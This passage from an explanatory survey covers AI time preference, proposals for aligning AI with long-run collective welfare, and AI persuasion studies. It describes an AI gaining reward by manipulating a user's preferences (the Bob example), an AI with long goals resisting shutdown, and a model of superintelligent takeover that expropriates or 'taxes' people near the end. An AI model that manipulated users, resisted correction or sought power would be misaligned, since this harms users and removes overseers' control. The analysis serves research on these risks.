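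Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a similar divide when they tested 30 models on an investment choice with a deadline. The options were $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years. If the investor needs the money within one to five years, only the $20,000 will arrive in time. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always chose the $20,000 in these cases. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose it about half the time, mostly because it picked whichever option was listed first. This tests whether a model understands deadlines rather than how patient it is, but a measure of patience means little for a model that doesn't understand them.

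| Study | Models named | What the choices showed |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | GPT-4o | A close fit to a hyperbola |
| Mazyaki and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 nano, Grok 3 and 3 mini, two DeepSeek models, two Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, Gemma 3, two Qwen3 | Only two followed instructions about time |
| Tak and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 | Mostly no orderly discounting |
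| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, questionnaire | Qwen3-4B and 8B, Claude, Gemini | Patient answers, unstable in Qwen3 |
| Rios-Sialer and colleagues, deadlines | 30 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Leading models coherent, many others not |
| Fish and colleagues | Leading models released from May 2024 to November 2025 | Recent models mostly consistent |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek have all released newer models than the ones named here. GPT-4o, the subject of the best-known result, is several generations old. Current leading models may not show either the disorder that Tak and colleagues found or hyperbolic discounting.

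### From answers to advice and action

A questionnaire matters most if it predicts what a model will recommend or do. Mazeika and colleagues tested this for general preferences by asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a museum. More than 60% of the time, the largest models named the option that their earlier choices had ranked highest. This is some evidence that the rankings predict answers to open questions, but the test did not cover patience and measured only what the models said. Fish and colleagues found that models which favoured equality in one of their tests also leaned more towards the US Democratic Party in other evaluations. They did not report a similar comparison for patience.

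There are good reasons to expect a model's own choices to differ from the advice it gives. A model that chooses between $50 today and $80 in 100 days will not receive either sum or have to wait. In one written trace, Qwen3-4B generated a long discussion of whether an AI could receive money before it chose $30 over $20. A good adviser would not apply its own discount rate, k, to every client. It should tell someone with savings to wait for the $80, but might tell someone who faces eviction tomorrow to take the $50. A test of advice would describe many such clients to a model and check whether its recommendations fit their circumstances and goals.

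A stronger test would have the model make decisions with consequences over many rounds. For example, it could manage the fishing town's lake in a simulation, with instructions to keep residents satisfied. If the model scored well on a patience questionnaire but let residents empty the lake because they complained about every catch limit, its score would have been a misleading guide to its behavior.

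These tests of time preference all concern money, usually for whoever is choosing, and the longest delay before a payment is ten years. None of them covers benefits to people not yet born, so even a reliable estimate of k would show nothing about how a model weighs future generations.

Researchers could ask models the questions that Cropper, Frederick and others asked people about saving lives now or later. They would need to vary the wording widely, since it greatly affected people's answers. A model trained on those studies might also repeat their findings. Researchers would learn more by asking it to advise the town about the spawning grounds, without mentioning future residents in the prompt, and checking whether its advice took them into account.

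## Proposals for aligning an AI with collective long-run welfare

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want or what is good for them. Collective long-run welfare is how well people fare as a group over time, including those not yet born. Instant ratings are a poor guide to it, because raters often can't foresee how an answer will affect them later, and people not yet born can't rate anything. Most proposed replacements address raters' lack of foresight, and only a few give any weight to the unborn.

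### What people want on reflection

Developers could train a system on the judgements people make once they have the facts and have had time to think. The apprentice bookkeeper, for example, would rate the AI's help after a year instead of after each answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes a test of this kind, called reflective endorsement. It measures how much people would want to change about a period when they look back on it. Developers would reject any AI behaviour that leaves people more dissatisfied than a set limit allows.

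In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious version called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what humanity would collectively want if people knew more, thought more clearly and were more united. It is hard to see how anyone could check the result, since these people are hypothetical and nobody can ask them what they want.

Considered judgements are most useful when a momentary choice conflicts with a plan the person still endorses, as when someone watches a video instead of taking the language lesson she scheduled. They help less when the harm falls on other people. For example, a resident of a fishing town could reflect for a year and still prefer large catches now, even if they leave the lake empty after her death.

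The main objection is that the AI has had time to influence the person making the later judgement. If the apprentice has stopped caring whether she can do the accounts alone, she may look back happily on a year in which the AI did them for her.

### Aspirations instead of preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue against aligning AI with people's aggregated preferences. People say they want an accurate and honest AI, but they often reward one that flatters them. Kazeev and Phan would train AI to be what people say they want. Its objective would be competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. If no answer respected all the limits, the AI would decline. Developers would test it against results instead of ratings, for example by checking whether a business plan produced a working business.

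An AI that promotes long-run welfare also has to be honest, because an AI judged only on results could learn to lie to people for their own good. For instance, it might exaggerate a treatment's chance of success because hopeful patients are more likely to keep taking their medicine.

In the fishing town, such an adviser would tell residents that a plan will empty the lake, even if they hated hearing it, but it would not tell them which plan to choose. Kazeev and Phan treat growth versus conservation as a legitimate disagreement, on which an AI should present a range of reasonable views. They also judge results by the user's goal, so if the town wants the largest possible catch over the next 20 years, a plan that empties the lake is a competent answer. The proposal would give the town better information, but it leaves open how much later residents should count.

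Critics also say that these limits reflect Western values. Kazeev and Phan reply that each limit can be tested against something other than public opinion, such as whether a forecast comes true. That reply is more convincing for accuracy than for lawfulness, because a town can predictably apply a law that is unfair to everyone born later.

### Public deliberation and votes for the unborn

A representative group of the public could instead hear evidence, debate it and agree on principles for developers to use in training. People who lost the argument would at least have been heard, and anyone could read the principles. Deliberation can also include the interests of later generations, as it did in Yahaba.

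Kazeev and Phan discuss a similar proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in which everyone with a stake negotiates the standards an AI should follow. They object that majorities have often supported excluding other people, and that people with harmful values may approve those values when they negotiate.

A more basic problem for long-run welfare is that most of the people affected haven't been born and can't take part. Seth Baum argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that designers who want an AI to follow society's views must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Designers could decide that people born in 2150 count, but would still have no way to measure their views. Owe and Baum found in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that most work on AI and sustainability aimed to sustain the environment for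 human benefit, and they called for more attention to the distant future and to nonhumans.

A trustee could vote on behalf of future residents. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents want to empty a lake and 400 want to preserve it. If the trustee has 300 votes, preservation wins by 700 to 600. But if the trustee has 6,000 votes, one for each person expected over the next six generations, current residents can't outvote the trustee even if they all agree. Choosing the number of votes is a moral decision much like choosing a discount rate.

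### Four advisers for one lake

If the town asks an AI to choose between Plan A (10 units of fish a year for 20 years, then an empty lake) and Plan B (6 units a year forever), the AI's recommendation depends on what it learned from.

| What the adviser learned from | Likely recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instant ratings | Plan A | A catch of 10 pleases residents more than a catch of 6, every year for 20 years |
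| Considered opinions | Plan B, if most residents care enough about later catches | On reflection, many people want later generations to do at least as well as their own |
| A binding vote | Whichever plan wins, with a catch limit for everyone if it is Plan B | Some residents will hold back only if others must do the same |
| Equal weight for all generations | Plan B, or something stricter | Plan B's benefits never end |

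Collecting ratings for longer would not necessarily help the first adviser. If residents' satisfaction matches their catch, Plan A's total of 200 units stays ahead until year 34, when Plan B's total reaches 204, so even with 30 years of ratings the adviser would recommend emptying the lake.

The second adviser would learn different things depending on how the town worded its questions, just as wording changed the answers in the surveys about saving lives. Residents could also ignore the advice, and a greedy minority would be enough to empty the lake, as in Hauser and colleagues' games without a vote.

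A binding vote solves that problem, but only living residents take part. Fishing families would lose the most under Plan B, and if they were a majority, they could choose Plan A.

The adviser that gives all generations equal weight would recommend Plan B whatever the residents thought. But it would need a limit like the one Parfit proposed, because otherwise it might recommend that living people make huge sacrifices for tiny permanent gains.

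### Satisfying people by changing what they want

An adviser trained to satisfy residents could also succeed by changing their minds. If it convinced them that an empty lake was no great loss, their ratings could stay high after year 20 even though nobody was fishing.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how ordinary training methods can reward this. In one of their examples, an AI can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he gives the first one a score of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one a score of 100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the total after n conspiracy theories is

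total = −100 + 100 × (n − 1)

The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten. An AI that maximises the total over three or more steps will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although nobody programmed it to manipulate him.

To prevent this, developers have to decide which version of Bob should judge the AI. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers and find a problem with each.

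| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converting him pays off after a few steps |
| Bob's at the end | Converting him pays off immediately, because his original objection no longer counts |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a believer, the AI keeps him one |
| Bob's as it would have developed without the AI | The AI can't help him develop any better than that, and may still influence him |
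| Bob's at each moment, with any influence on his preferences forbidden | The AI can often do nothing at all |
| Bob's about the next step only | Tricks that work immediately still pay off |
| That of one version of Bob chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the version |
| That of every version Bob could become | Often only doing nothing is acceptable to all of them |

Carroll and colleagues think systems that recommend videos or posts come closest to the first row. They compare the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback to the second row, because people judge an answer after it may have influenced them. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness if developers use it alone.

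Respecting someone's original wishes can also go badly. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition persuades him to become one. He dislikes the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because it still follows his earlier preferences.

Changing how far ahead the AI looks doesn't fully solve the problem either. An AI that looks only a short way ahead has no time to manipulate people slowly or benefit from doing so, but it also misses later harms. Clickbait, for example, gets more clicks now but makes people trust the site less later, so an AI that looks further ahead may avoid it.

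These examples are small mathematical models with invented scores. They show which behaviour would score highest, but a real system might never discover it, or might be unable to carry it out.

### How persuasive AI already is

Recent experiments suggest that AI can change people's opinions more effectively than skilled humans can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), analyses 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the studies of political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The next table compares their results with those of people who chatted about an unrelated, neutral topic.

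| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, and the researchers had paid them for an average of about eight hours of preparation. But they took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could rarely tell when a persuader was making things up.

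The AI also influenced how much people gave to charity. In a separate study, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

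These results are strong evidence that AI can shift opinions on particular policies, but they don't show that it can change deeper values such as concern for future generations. The researchers also told the AI to persuade people, so the experiments can't show whether an AI trained to satisfy its users would start persuading them without being told to. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas an assistant that people use every day could renew the effect before it faded. Even a temporary effect could decide a binding vote on the lake.

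Restricting the largest models would not remove the risk. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes earlier experiments with more than 76,000 people, 19 models and over 700 political issues. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports that developers in the same research could train very small models to persuade as well as large commercial ones. It is less clear whether an AI needs personal information about its audience to be persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one study in which messages tailored to people's personalities were significantly more persuasive, and another in which personalisation had only small effects.

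### Putting limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran think that AI will inevitably influence what people want, so they propose limits on how it does so. Under Constructive Alignment, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being over time while meeting five conditions:

- It should not put the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values into lasting conflict.
- The person should endorse the result afterwards.
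- The person's preferences should not move too far or too fast because of the AI.
- The AI should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unclear what the person wants, the AI should keep their options open.

To measure an AI's influence, Kanwal and Tran compare people's preferences under the AI with what they would have been under a baseline, such as a human tutor. They set one ceiling for the gap at any moment and another for the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose residents' average support for a catch limit is 50 out of 100 under the baseline and 48 with the AI, every month for a year. The monthly gap of 2 stays below a ceiling of 3, but the gaps add up to 24 over the year, which exceeds a total ceiling of 20. The method can therefore detect a small, lasting influence that ratings of single answers would miss.

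This also addresses the main weakness of reflective endorsement, because the AI could not win people's approval by first changing their preferences. The gap is hard to measure, because nobody can observe what one resident would have wanted without the AI. However, a company could estimate the average effect by giving the AI to some randomly chosen people and the baseline to others.

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline and ceilings open, and accept that both involve moral judgements. They acknowledge that a baseline without the AI is a poor standard when people's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. In a town already losing interest in its lake, a strict limit on influence could stop the AI from doing much to reverse the trend. The conditions also concern the people who use the AI, so they protect later residents only to the extent that users care about those residents.

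### Paternalism and speaking for the unborn

Paternalism means overriding people for their own good. Steering a town toward Plan B when its residents prefer another plan is not mainly paternalistic, because Plan B restricts present residents mainly to protect others, as a law against poisoning a neighbour's well does. Protecting others justifies some restrictions, but it doesn't give an AI company the right to impose them.

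The company could instead have the AI describe what each plan would leave to each generation, and let residents vote. The AI should make the best case for both plans, because the persuasion experiments suggest that an adviser could make 37 claims for one and very few for the other.

Anyone who speaks for future generations has to guess what those people will want, which is much riskier for religion or ways of living than for basic needs. The town could therefore let its trustee vote only on decisions that would cause losses later residents could not reverse, such as emptying the lake. Present residents could still make ordinary decisions about prices, boats and fishing seasons without the trustee.

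### Fixing today's values for good

Value lock-in means that one period's values become so entrenched that later people can't change them. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that training AI to follow a fixed morality would freeze the values of one moment as if they were universal. They point out that many democracies treated privacy and freedom of movement as near-inviolable before the COVID-19 pandemic, then quickly came to see restrictions on them as responsible.

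Regularly retraining the AI on people's current preferences might not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that once an AI has led Bob to believe in conspiracy theories, he will ask for more of them each time its developers consult him.

Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of their minimum standards with the reasons for it, so that the public could challenge them. Another safeguard is to prefer choices that later people can undo. If the town regrets Plan B, it can raise its catch the following year, whereas Plan A may leave no fish to restock the lake. An AI that favoured Plan B for this reason would leave later residents free to act on values that differ from today's.

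### Humanity has no single aim

Sornette and colleagues also argue that humanity has no coherent set of aims for an AI to adopt. They cite Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. The fishing town could run into this problem if it considered a third option, emptying the lake and investing some of the proceeds.

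| Equal-sized group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing families | Empty the lake and spend | Preserve the lake | Empty the lake and invest |
| Nature lovers | Preserve the lake | Empty the lake and invest | Empty the lake and spend |
| Savers | Empty the lake and invest | Empty the lake and spend | Preserve the lake |

Two-thirds of residents prefer spending to preserving, two-thirds prefer preserving to investing, and two-thirds prefer investing to spending. A majority would therefore prefer another option to whichever one an AI recommends.

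Not every disagreement has this structure. If residents choose only a yearly catch, and each prefers amounts closer to her own ideal, the median proposal beats any other in a majority vote. Players in Hauser and colleagues' game used this rule to preserve their pools. An AI could also apply it, but whoever limited the vote to the catch would have considerable power over the result.

According to Sornette and colleagues, people share the aim of human survival, but this rules out some outcomes without settling the trade-offs between others. People can agree more about what to do than about their aims. For example, economists and philosophers who disagreed about pure time preference still largely accepted a 2% discount rate. An AI could act on such agreement without a complete ranking of everything humanity values.

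### Whether a short-sighted AI is safer

An AI can serve people's long-run welfare without having long-run goals itself. An engineer can calculate whether a dam will hold for a century without wanting to run it for a century. Similarly, an AI could forecast the state of the lake in 2176 while aiming only to give a good answer today. If its goal were to keep the lake full until 2176, it would have a reason to stop residents from switching it off or changing the catch limit.

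Some researchers think short-sighted AI would be safer. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) cites Carlsmith and Thornley for the view that AIs with short-term interests are less likely to seek power or resist shutdown, but warns that designing AI this way could backfire.

Thompson's model has an AI that is far stronger than people, cares nothing for them and wants what they produce. If it takes everything, it gets S now but only s in each later period, because people have less reason to work. If it takes a moderate share, which Thompson calls taxing, it gets T in every period. It gives each period δ times the weight of the one before, so a patient AI has a δ close to 1. Taxing is at least as good for the AI when

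δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes when δ is at least 0.67. With a δ of 0.5, taking everything is worth 110 to it and taxing is worth 80, so it takes everything. With a δ of 0.9, taking everything is worth 190 and taxing is worth 400, so it taxes. The patient AI preserves people's ability to produce for the same reason a selfish but patient town would preserve its lake.

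Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. But Thompson assumes that the AI would still gain from human work, arguing that its own computing power would have better uses than routine production. If the AI could build machines that did the work more cheaply, it would lose that reason to leave people anything.

Thompson asks how an AI would treat people once it was too strong to control, whereas the case for short-sighted AI is mainly about whether an AI would try to become that strong. A patient AI has more reason to spend years gaining power, because it values what it could do with that power later. So short-sightedness could make a takeover less likely but more destructive if it happened. Even the patient AI in Thompson's model leaves people only enough to keep them producing.
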